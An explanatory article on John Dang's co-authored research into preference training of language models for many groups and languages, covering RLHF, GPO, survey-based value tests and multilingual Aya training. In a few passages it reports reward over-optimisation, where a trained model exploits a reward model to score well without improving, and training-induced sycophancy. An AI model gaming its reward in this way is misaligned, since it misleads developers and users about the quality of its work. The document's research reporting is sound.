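# John Dang's research on aligning language models to many groups and languages

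## What is the argument, and what is wrong with one set of preferences for everyone?

John Dang is a machine-learning researcher who works on preference training, the stage at which developers adjust a language model to favour answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. The papers he has co-authored support the argument that when developers tune this stage on English, or on the pooled preferences of a majority, the model serves speakers of other languages and members of other groups less well, and that better methods and data can narrow the gap. No single paper supports the whole argument, and Dang shares credit for each with his co-authors.

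Dang finished a master's degree in computer science at UCLA in December 2023 and joined the AI company Cohere's research lab a month later. On a personal page from his time there, he names two questions behind his research: what limits today's methods of alignment (the work of making models act on human values and intentions), and how to better uphold values such as helpfulness, harmlessness and fairness. He has since left Cohere, and a profile on the sales-data site Humantic AI lists him on the founding team of the start-up Adaption from September 2025. Sara Hooker, who advised him at Cohere, co-founded Adaption and has raised $50 million for it, as Kahn reported in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (2026).

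Dang was the second of three authors on two papers from UCLA. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared two ways of asking annotators what they think of an answer. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) proposed GPO, a method that predicts a group's preferences from a few of its known answers. Dang then turned to languages at Cohere, where he was first author of *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), a study of preference training beyond English and Chinese. The model-sharing site Hugging Face also lists him as lead author of an article on Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse models.

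### How preference training works

The standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that they have already fine-tuned on example answers. The model produces two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and an annotator picks one. From many thousands of such picks the developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score $r$. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links scores to picks:

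$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r(A) - r(B)))}$$

The probability that annotators pick A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A scores 1 point higher, and about 95% when A scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by lowering the average loss across comparisons, where the loss for each comparison is $-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$.

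The reward model then takes the annotators' place. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since a reward model is only an approximation, developers also charge a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their distributions over answers differ, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, the odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by $\exp((r(A) - r(B))/\beta)$.

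Monolithic RLHF pools all annotators' choices to train one reward model, without using any information about who made each choice.

### What pooling does to a minority

Suppose two groups compare the same two answers, A and B. Group 1 supplies 90% of the comparisons and picks A 80% of the time. Group 2 supplies the other 10% and picks A 20% of the time. A therefore wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the pooled comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. If the penalty weight is 0.1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often, training multiplies the odds of A by roughly 35,000. The trained model practically always gives A, the answer group 2 rejects in 80% of its comparisons.

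Pooling explains only part of this. With a penalty weight of 1, training on the same reward model would lead to A 74% of the time, the same share as in the pooled picks. The lighter penalty of 0.1 turns that preference into near certainty, and it would do the same for any group. With a reward model fitted to group 2 alone, it would give odds of about a million to one on B, even though a fifth of group 2's picks went to A.

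It helps to work out how often each group would get the answer it would have picked under different policies.

| What the model gives | Group 1 | Group 2 | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| A 74% of the time, like the pool | 64% | 36% | 62% |
| A half of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A to group 1, B to group 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The even split treats the groups alike, but group 2 gains thirty points while group 1, which is nine times larger, loses thirty. Anyone who gives each person equal weight therefore has a reason to prefer "always A". This is the most serious reply to the critics of monolithic RLHF, and some of them accept it in part. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in their survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, grant that aggregation is useful when a system must choose one action, as with a single policy on what to refuse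 for all users. But a chatbot mostly answers one person at a time, and the conflict disappears in the last row of the table because the model has information about who is asking. How much of the problem is real conflict and how much is missing information about the user varies with the question.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the complaint about pooling into a theorem. They first showed that the pooled preference is an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share $\eta$ of the data. They then derived a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those that would fit group $u$:

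$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - \eta(u))}{4D}$$

$D$ bounds the size of the features that the reward model uses, and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With just two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, which is 0.6 in the example above. The numerator is 0.54 for group 2 and 0.06 for group 1, so the guaranteed error is nine times larger for the minority. A second bound covers the loss in the finished model, compared with a model trained for that group alone, and it also grows as the group gets smaller or more unusual. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. The name is fair in that more data from the same mix cannot remove the error, but the proof assumes a linear reward model and gives only a lower bound, so it does not establish how large the loss is in practice.

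They measured this effect in two experiments. In the smaller one, they trained GPT-2 to write film reviews from a pool in which 80% of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The model wrote positive but long reviews, even though a review can easily be both positive and short, which would have satisfied both groups. In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, and the team varied the ratio between two groups with different preferences. At 1:1, the reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. That fell to 49% at 2:1, no better than guessing, and to 42% at 10:1, while accuracy for the majority stayed near 72%.

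*MaxMin-RLHF* sorts annotators into groups by which of several reward models best predicts their choices, then keeps training the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. On one dataset, the resulting model's win rate against the model before this training (the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer) was 57.5% for one group and 60% for the other. Monolithic RLHF on a 10:1 pool had win rates of 55% and 45%. The majority therefore had no measurable loss, a much better outcome than the even split in the table. However, the test had only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the answers.

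### What it would mean to represent everyone

An earlier study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared models' answers with those of Americans in opinion polls. Zhao, Dang and Grover took that work as a starting point for GPO. In their summary, models over-emphasise the opinions of privileged demographics, and prompting does little to correct this. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues set out a programme for addressing the problem, called pluralistic alignment, which means representing or adapting to the differing values of many people instead of one average.

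The programme has three possible goals. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Under the Overton goal, a model lays out the range of positions people hold. Under the steerable goal, it answers faithfully from a stated perspective, such as that of people with limited mobility. Under the distributional goal, its answers over many runs match the share of the population that holds each view, say 50% for expansion, 30% for expansion with exemptions and 20% for no change.

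The approach in the second row of the table above meets the distributional goal exactly, yet it gives people the answer they want less often than "always A" does. Wu and Bodhwani give a starker example, in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall total right. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model serves any particular group, whether a method's defenders or its critics cite it.

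### The answers on offer, and the way of asking

All of this takes the comparisons as given, but in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined where they come from and found a problem that separate reward models cannot fix. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers that the researchers had arranged to differ in values. Some prompts contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with survival (roughly, personal autonomy with economic and physical security). Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' answers expressed secular and self-expression values, a range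 that matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

In one of their examples, a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. Annotators normally choose among at most four answers sampled from a model, and in the study an average of only 15% of such sets included at least one traditional answer. If all the answers are secular, annotators who want a religious one can't express that preference, whereas Group 2 in the worked example could at least vote for B.

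Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised the share of response sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. This technique also worked far better for preference training than sampling separately from all 21 models. They used it to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

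Their survey also gives some support to using a single model. Most people's scores clustered around the balanced answers rather than splitting neatly into two camps, so a more balanced default would suit many people whom the current one does not. The tilt was weaker when the prompts were in French, Italian or Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values without being instructed to. The results for the models call for some caution because GPT-4o classified their answers, and its accuracy on answers with known labels ranged from 80% to 91%.

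Even with a good set of answers, preferences depend on how they are collected. Bansal and colleagues collected two kinds of feedback on the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model: scores from 1 to 7 for each answer alone, and direct choices between two answers. When they converted the scores into choices, the two kinds disagreed in nearly 60% of comparisons, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo. That figure includes every case in which one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Human annotators reversed the winner in only about 14% of comparisons.

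The effect on evaluation is more troubling. The same team trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When human judges chose between answers directly, the system built on choices had a win rate of 45% against an older OpenAI model, compared with 39% for the system built on scores. When the judges gave scores instead, the system built on scores came out slightly ahead. The 80% and 20% in the worked example therefore depend partly on how people were asked, and a claim that a new method serves a group better is more reliable if it still holds when people are asked in a different way.

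### What adapting to groups can and cannot do

For a model to take account of who is asking, someone has to tell it what each group wants. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model given a demographic label may rely on stereotypes instead of what members of the group have said. Dividing the population into smaller groups doesn't easily solve this, because each group then has fewer respondents. Zhao, Dang and Grover raise a different concern about their own method, that a model will reproduce harm if it follows a group's biased or harmful recorded preferences.

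Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful tests of such adaptation in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They used answers from opinion polls to adapt four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to each of 13 American groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. Their strongest method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. After training, the models matched every group better, but some groups gained more than others. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and this gap roughly doubled after the same amount of training for each group. Training also changed how readily the models deferred to users, even on questions unrelated to identity, and the size of the change depended on the target group.

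The worry about stereotypes applies to the design of the test. For each question, the researchers treated the group's most common answer as right and any other as wrong. A group that splits 55 to 45 therefore produces the same training signal as one that splits 95 to 5. The researchers acknowledge this and do not claim to capture the spread of opinion within a group. Still, the procedure disadvantages the minority within each group, such as the 45% in the first example, as monolithic RLHF does with minorities in the whole population.

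Describing a group in the prompt, without any training, did little to make the models choose that group's answers. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the unadapted models chose the target group's answer 29.1% of the time. A one-line description of the group raised this to 30.2%, and DPO raised it to 40.6%. The prompt carried a single label while DPO had thousands of examples, and Zhao, Xiao and colleagues read the prompt's result as a minimum. Larger models may get more out of a label than these small ones did. Zhang and colleagues also used a prompt, which drew out traditional answers that the models could already write but seldom gave. Prompting seems good at widening the range of answers, but on this evidence it is poor at finding where a particular group stands in that range, which requires data from the group.

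## Can a model learn a group's preferences from a few answers?

Most groups will never supply enough data to train their own reward model. With GPO, Zhao and colleagues tried to learn a group's preferences from 15 or 20 answered survey questions. They assumed that groups differ in regular ways, so that a model trained on the answers of many groups can predict a new group's preferences from a small sample.

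### How GPO works

GPO leaves the language model unchanged and adds a second, much smaller model. The language model only turns text into numbers. It processes a question together with one possible answer, and GPO averages the internal vectors for all the tokens (word pieces) into a single embedding $x$, a list of numbers that represents the question-answer pair. A question with four options gives four embeddings, each with a score $y$, the share of the group that chose that option.

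The small model is a six-layer transformer, the same kind of network that language models use. At each training step, GPO picks a group $g$ at random and splits its $n$ scored answers into $m$ examples and $n-m$ targets. The transformer receives the examples with their scores and the targets with a zero in place of the score, and it has to predict what is missing. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{targets}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, C)\Big]$$

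where $C$ is the set of $m$ examples with their scores, $\theta$ stands for the transformer's parameters, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the transformer gives to the true score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over groups and splits. Since the group and the number of examples keep changing, memorising one group's answers does not help much. The transformer has to learn how to infer a group's views from examples, which is why the approach is known as meta-learning. For a new group, someone supplies a few scored answers and the transformer predicts the rest, with no retraining of either model.

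Zhao and colleagues made two changes to the standard transformer. Language models use positional encodings to track word order, but the order of survey answers should not affect the prediction, so GPO drops the encodings. Without them, the transformer could not tell which score goes with which embedding, so GPO joins each embedding $x$ and its score $y$ into one token.

The other change restricts attention, the mechanism through which each token draws information from others. Examples may attend to one another, but targets may attend only to the examples. Otherwise, a prediction about gun control could depend on which other unanswered questions were in the batch, even though those questions contain no information about the group. The restriction also matches the objective, which treats the targets as independent once the examples are known. Finally, GPO rescales the predictions for each question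 so that the shares add up to 1.

### Scoring a prediction

The first test used OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues compiled from Pew Research Center polls. Zhao and colleagues took 500 questions on which Americans often disagree and 22 groups defined by traits such as party, income, race and religion. The options usually run along a scale, say from "a great deal" to "not at all", so a near miss should cost less than a wild one. The Wasserstein distance (WD) captures this by measuring how much probability one would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. The alignment score averages over all questions $Q$:

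$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}(P_1(q), P_2(q))}{N-1}\right]$$

$N$ is the number of options, leaving out refusals, and $N-1$ is the largest possible distance.

Suppose a group's true shares on a four-option question are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the model predicts 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. The running totals over the first three options are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95 for the group, and 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90 for the model. They differ by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, which add up to a distance of 0.20. Dividing the distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of about 0.93.

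That is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who knows nothing about the group would score 0.75 on this question by giving every option 25%, or by predicting that everybody picks the first option. Useful scores fall in a narrow range near the top, where a few hundredths can be a large improvement.

### What the experiments found

A second test used 2,554 international survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and covered 14 countries, including Nigeria, Egypt, Japan and Brazil. Many of the questions have options with no natural order, so Zhao and colleagues scored the test with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two distributions without regard to the order of the options. They ran both tests with the language models Alpaca-7B (with 15 example questions) and Llama2-13B-chat (with 20). They trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the others.

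GPO beat the next-best method by an average of 7.1% on the American groups and 8.4% on the countries. The next-best method was usually in-context fine-tuning, which trains the language model itself to use a group's answers in its prompt. In-context fine-tuning took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO.

Naming the group in the prompt helped only a little, and Llama2 still tended to put too much probability on one option. Including the group's example answers in the prompt made the predictions worse than giving no information. Training a separate reward model for each group did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, probably because the model overfit to so little data.

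Zhao and colleagues suspected that prompting failed because the models were unfamiliar with the format of the example prompts. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Spectrum Tuning*. They compared pretrained models with versions tuned to follow instructions, on tasks such as predicting a person's next answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Both models in the GPO experiments had been instruction-tuned. When Sorensen and colleagues instead trained pretrained models on many tasks of this kind, much as GPO trains its small transformer, the models usually kept or improved their ability to adapt. Prompting may therefore have failed partly because the models had been tuned for chat.

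Giving GPO a description of the group did not help, and in one set of runs it lowered the score from 0.946 to 0.926. GPO's small transformer has no general knowledge, so a label such as "Hindu" provides little information about a group that was not in its training data.

A language model does have that knowledge, and Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) drew on it in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* by fine-tuning models to predict how named groups had answered 3,229 other Pew questions. On OpinionQA, this cut the distance between predicted and real answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best prompting method. It also worked for groups absent from the training data, using only the group's name. A name can therefore be enough if the model has first learned from plenty of survey data about other groups.

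The size of the figures suggests that Suh and colleagues scaled their distances as Zhao and colleagues did. If so, the two sets of results can be compared.

| Prediction on OpinionQA | Answers needed from the group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every option | None | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted with the group's name | None | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned on other survey questions | None | 0.91 |
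| GPO with Alpaca-7B | 15 questions | 0.95 |
| A resample of the group's own respondents | – | 0.97 |

GPO comes close to the limit that sampling error sets, but it had an easier test than Suh and colleagues' models. The figure is from its best setting, with 80% of the groups in training. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues describe holding out groups but not questions, so GPO, unlike those models, had apparently trained on other groups' answers to the questions it was tested on.

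Groups often resemble one another. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that the full distributions of Democrats' and Republicans' answers were similar even on many questions where most Democrats and most Republicans fall on opposite sides. Predicting the average answer of the training groups might therefore do well, but Zhao and colleagues did not include that baseline. Learning this average could explain much of GPO's lead over prompting, but not its lead over in-context fine-tuning, which learned from the same training groups. Zhao and colleagues do show GPO shifting its predictions in the right direction for particular groups, such as Hindus on climate change, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much of its score comes from such shifts.

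The test on individuals is a useful complement because people vary a good deal within any group. Zhao and colleagues took 100 participants from each of 15 surveys and used 12 of each person's answers to predict another 18. GPO was the most accurate method across the topics.

### From survey answers to written ones

None of these tests required the language model to write anything. Zhao and colleagues proposed two ways to use GPO for free-form text but left both to later work. A developer could sample several responses and keep the one that GPO predicts the group would like best, or use GPO's predictions as the reward in RLHF.

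Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested the prediction step on real conversations. They used data on which chatbot replies people preferred, from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study focused on values and controversial topics. GPO predicted the preferred reply 54% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary reward model with no information about the user was right 62% to 71% of the time.

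The comparison put GPO at a disadvantage. The ordinary reward model learned from the full datasets, with tens of thousands of comparisons, while GPO had only 23 training users from Chatbot Arena and 280 from PRISM. Ryan and colleagues had also kept only the pairs on which automated judges disagreed. Still, the result is awkward for critics of pooling, because a large pool of other people's choices was more useful than a little knowledge of the person. GPO probably did worse on chat than on surveys because every group in a survey answers the same questions, while chatbot users write their own.

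Several later methods also learn from a few examples but adapt the model differently. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds each person's reward model as a weighted mix of shared ones and learns starting weights that a few examples can quickly adjust. Its training also gives extra weight to people whose preferences are hard to predict, a group that average accuracy can hide. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a description of the user and a scoring guide, then draws on the preferences of similar users. Its reported average gain over earlier methods is 2.31% on tests of personalised reward models, so progress on chat preferences has been slow.

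In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) went beyond predicting a user's preferences and used the user's choices to adjust the parameters of the language model that writes the answer. In a toy problem with two kinds of simulated user, their reward model's accuracy rose from 75% with no examples to 97% with ten. Real people vary more than that, so the result is more a proof of concept than an estimate of how well the method would work for them.

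*No Preference Left Behind* (2024) introduces a method for training a model to express a group's different beliefs in proportion to how common they are. In one example, a model trained with DPO leaned towards a belief held by 56% of the group, while a model trained with the new method expressed one held by 8%. This is only one output, but the overall distribution of the new model's answers was also much closer to the group's.

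Other researchers have reused GPO. In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) let each group train a copy of the small transformer on its own data and send only the updated parameters to a central server, which averages them. This keeps each group's answers private. The alignment score was about 4% higher than with central training. They also report 46% faster convergence, but that compares 634 rounds of communication with 1,180 passes through the data in central training. Each round included six local passes, so total computation probably went up.

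Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) then used these predictors as rewards in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, one of the uses Zhao and colleagues had proposed. However, the language model still only assigned shares to survey options or ranked them. Its score also measured agreement with the predictors, not with the people surveyed, so the study shows that a model can learn from such rewards but not that the groups would approve of the result. Because one model had to serve every country, the team had to combine the countries' rewards, which brings back the conflict between groups that GPO avoids by adapting to one group at a time.

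Zhao and colleagues' warning about groups with harmful preferences would also matter more with free-form text. They add that people could use responses tailored to a group to persuade its members to act unethically, and that fitting a group's preferences may make a model less helpful or more harmful in other ways.

### Do surveys measure a model's values?

The surveys themselves are also disputed. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Either change often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The country a model seems to resemble can therefore depend on the order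 of the options.

Khan and colleagues also prompted the models to answer as people from particular countries would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt with examples reduced this ratio to 1.9. Another country's answers were therefore a better guide than the prompted model's, which is another reason to include the missing baseline of an average over training groups.

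This criticism applies only partly to GPO, which predicts people's actual answers, and those don't change with the prompt. GPO also embeds each option separately, so the order of the options should matter little. The criticism applies more to the prompting baselines, because Zhao and colleagues took the models' opinions from next-token probabilities. Researchers can also ask a model to state the percentages, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines how the two methods can disagree about a group's most likely answer. GPO's exact margin over prompting may therefore depend on how Zhao and colleagues set up the prompts.

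Some researchers reply that models do have stable values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes work in which models' preferences stayed coherent through translation into seven languages, rephrasing and new option labels. Khan and colleagues re-examined one such finding, by Mazeika and colleagues, that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. When Khan's team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Coherence across rewordings is evidence of something stable, but given this result, it doesn't show that the model would express the same preference if it were free not to choose.

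Another possibility is that models' decisions are more stable than their questionnaire answers. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts made questionnaire scores vary by 9.3% (the standard deviation relative to the mean), compared with about 2% for choices in concrete scenarios. But in a simulated hiring task run by Khan and colleagues, asking for reasons before a rating produced large shifts in some of the models' cultural preferences. Decisions may therefore be stable when the wording changes but still shift when the procedure does. Khan and colleagues say that their work does not show such evaluations to be "fundamentally invalid", and they recommend that researchers register their designs in advance and try to overturn their own results.

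*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) used the World Values Survey in five countries and found that a model can closely match people's answers to each question separately and still get the relationships between answers wrong. GPO's alignment score would miss this error because it also takes one question at a time. A model could get a perfect score by correctly predicting what share of a group wants higher taxes and what share wants less immigration, even if it were wrong about how many people want both.

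## Does preference training in English carry over to other languages?

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang and colleagues found that preference training in English alone slightly improved a model's answers in 22 other languages. Spreading the same number of prompts over five languages improved the answers much more, even in languages outside the five.

### The shortage of data

Most languages have almost no recorded comparisons between answers, and paying people to make them is slow and expensive. Okapi, a 2023 project, translated English data instead and ran preference training separately for each of 26 languages. Multilingual models without preference training later outperformed Okapi's models. Dang and colleagues wanted to know whether the training methods or the data caused this, and they suspected the data. Machine translation produces phrasing that follows the source language,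 known as translationese, and a model trained on it learns to write the same way.

They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and machine-translated them into 22 languages. Each prompt got two answers. Command R+, a Cohere model trained for multilingual use, wrote one directly in the target language. Command, a weaker model that works mainly in English, wrote the other in English, and the team translated it. A reward model ranked the translated answer worse 91% of the time, so training on these pairs should steer a model away from the unnatural phrasing common in translated text.

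However, the weaker model wrote all the translated answers, so the reward model may have scored them lower for their content as well as their phrasing, and the 91% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Two ways to train

Dang and colleagues compared two training methods, one of which was DPO. For each pair of a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, it lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right)$$

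where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, the same function that links scores to picks in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and $\beta$ times that number takes the place of the reward score. At the start both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41 with the study's $\beta$ of 0.5.

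REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) has the model write $k$ new answers to each prompt during training. A reward model scores them, and the parameters move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j)\Big]\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$$

Here $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$ is the change that makes answer $y_i$ more likely, and the bracket is that answer's score minus the average score of the others. The study used $k=2$. If the two answers score 3 and 1, their weights are +2 and −2, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

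In this study, DPO, an offline method, learned only from answers that other models had written. RLOO, an online method, learned from the model's own answers and used only the prompts from the new dataset, so the contrast between native and translated answers affected only the DPO models.

### What more languages added

The starting point was Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on example answers in 23 languages but had not preference-trained. The five-language mixture had 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. The two 23-language mixtures had about 2,200 and 10,000 prompts per language. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 200 open-ended prompts per language and on a summarisation task in 15 languages. The table gives average win rates against the original model.

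| Training data | DPO, open-ended | RLOO, open-ended | DPO, summaries | RLOO, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3% | 46.4% | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| 5 languages, 50,000 | 43.8% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 65.1% |
| 23 languages, 50,000 | 47.0% | 54.0% | 53.0% | 70.7% |
| 23 languages, 230,000 | 50.2% | 53.4% | 56.7% | 68.9% |

The judge could call a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. RLOO with English only won 46.4% of comparisons and lost 38.9%. In languages outside the training mixture, RLOO's wins exceeded its losses by 7.3 points with English only and 19.4 points with five languages. For DPO, the margins were 2.0 and 3.8 points. Aya 23 had already learned all of these languages before preference training, so the result doesn't show that preferences carry over to a language the model barely knows.

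Dang and colleagues conclude that the improvement grows with both the number of languages and the number of examples. This describes DPO's open-ended results well. With RLOO, nearly all of the open-ended gain came from expanding to five languages, and the small differences after that are within sampling error. Summaries kept improving, from 65.1% with five languages to 70.7% with 23, but adding more data after that did not improve them further.

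The effect on English is harder to interpret. When the 50,000 prompts covered 23 languages instead of English alone, DPO's English win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5%, while RLOO's rose from 47.5% to 53.0%. Dang and colleagues take this as evidence that languages interfere with one another more under DPO. But the same change cut the number of English prompts from 50,000 to about 2,200. When the largest mixture included 10,000 English prompts alongside the other 22 languages, DPO reached 57.5% in English, the best of any run. DPO's earlier fall is therefore more likely due to too little English data than to interference. Some of it may also be chance, since it amounts to only 15 of the 200 test prompts.

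The largest RLOO run got markedly worse after half an epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data), whereas every other run was at its best after two. Dang and colleagues suggest over-optimisation, in which a model finds answers that score well without being better. More languages would give the model more weaknesses in the reward model to exploit. A simpler possibility is that the smaller runs may have stopped just before the same decline. They got through 100,000 prompts in two epochs, slightly fewer than the 115,000 in half an epoch of the largest run.

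Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues at Cohere later reported a clearer case of a weak judge in *North Small Translate* (2026). Online reinforcement learning made their translation model worse in a few low-resource languages (those with little training text), which they blame on the judge model's weakness in those languages. A light final round of DPO, aimed at the problem cases, raised average quality from 80.0% to 81.8%.

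The headline results of *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* come from two different models. The 54.4% win rate is from the five-language RLOO model, while the win rates against rivals, such as 72.4% against Meta's Llama-3-8B, are from the RLOO model trained on 230,000 prompts. Aya 23 already beat Llama-3 on 66.6% of prompts before preference training, which added 5.8 points. In English, the trained model lost to Llama-3 on 59% of prompts and won on 37.5%. Its overall lead came from languages such as Hebrew and Korean, where it won about 89% of the time. The training did little harm on other tests. Average scores on a multilingual knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 36.6% to 35.1% with RLOO.

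### Whose preferences these are

Cohere's reward model ranked the training pairs and GPT-4-Turbo judged the open-ended answers, with no human raters for either task. The team used different models because using one for both is a known source of bias. On a sample of answers across the 23 languages, the two models agreed 87.3% of the time, which could mean that both are good judges or that they share the same biases.

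The test prompts were also translated from English and came from a set whose compilers had avoided cultural and geographic references. A high win rate therefore means that GPT-4-Turbo preferred the model's answers on culturally neutral questions. Earlier work on the Aya models had found that such judgments correlate well with human judgments across languages. The win rates are weaker evidence of fluency, which the judge's instructions listed as one of several criteria. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues point out in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) that the study didn't check how accurately the judge applied these criteria.

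Model judges also tend to favour long answers. The best DPO model's summaries averaged 234 tokens, against 171 for RLOO and 138 for the original model. RLOO won more often than DPO even though its summaries were shorter, so length can't explain its lead over DPO, though it may explain a little of its lead over the original model.

### Aya Expanse

Cohere used these ideas in a family of released models, which Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aya Expanse*. The 8-billion-parameter version started with supervised training on the answers that a reward model scored highest from a pool of teacher models. It then had a 48.2% win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B. Merging, which averages the parameters of models trained on different language families, added 5.1 points. Preference training added another 7.1, for a final 60.4%. The team also merged models during preference training, so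 the gains from the two methods can't be fully separated.

The preference stage began with offline DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring teacher answers. In each of the three online rounds that followed, the current model generated new answers, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the rankings. Combining offline and online training worked better than either alone. Further rounds added little and sometimes led the model to exploit the reward model. Cohere kept the online training that had done well on Aya 23 but replaced RLOO with repeated DPO.

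The choice of judge mattered more than the preference training did. The win rate against Gemma 2 9B was 9.3 points higher when GPT-4o-mini was the judge than when the stronger GPT-4o was, and the bias reached 10 points in some comparisons. The team published the lower figures from GPT-4o.

In 2024, Aya Expanse beat open models of similar size from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, but those rankings are out of date. In Kocmi and colleagues' 2026 comparison, Cohere's own much larger Command A+ scored 76.5 on a new translation test, behind Google's Gemma 4 31B at 79.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 at 81.6, although it beat both on an older test. The Aya line has moved towards smaller models and more languages. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes Tiny Aya, which has 3.35 billion parameters and supports more than 70 languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual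 Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared it with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that Tiny Aya did best in the languages with the most data and lagged in low- and mid-resource ones.

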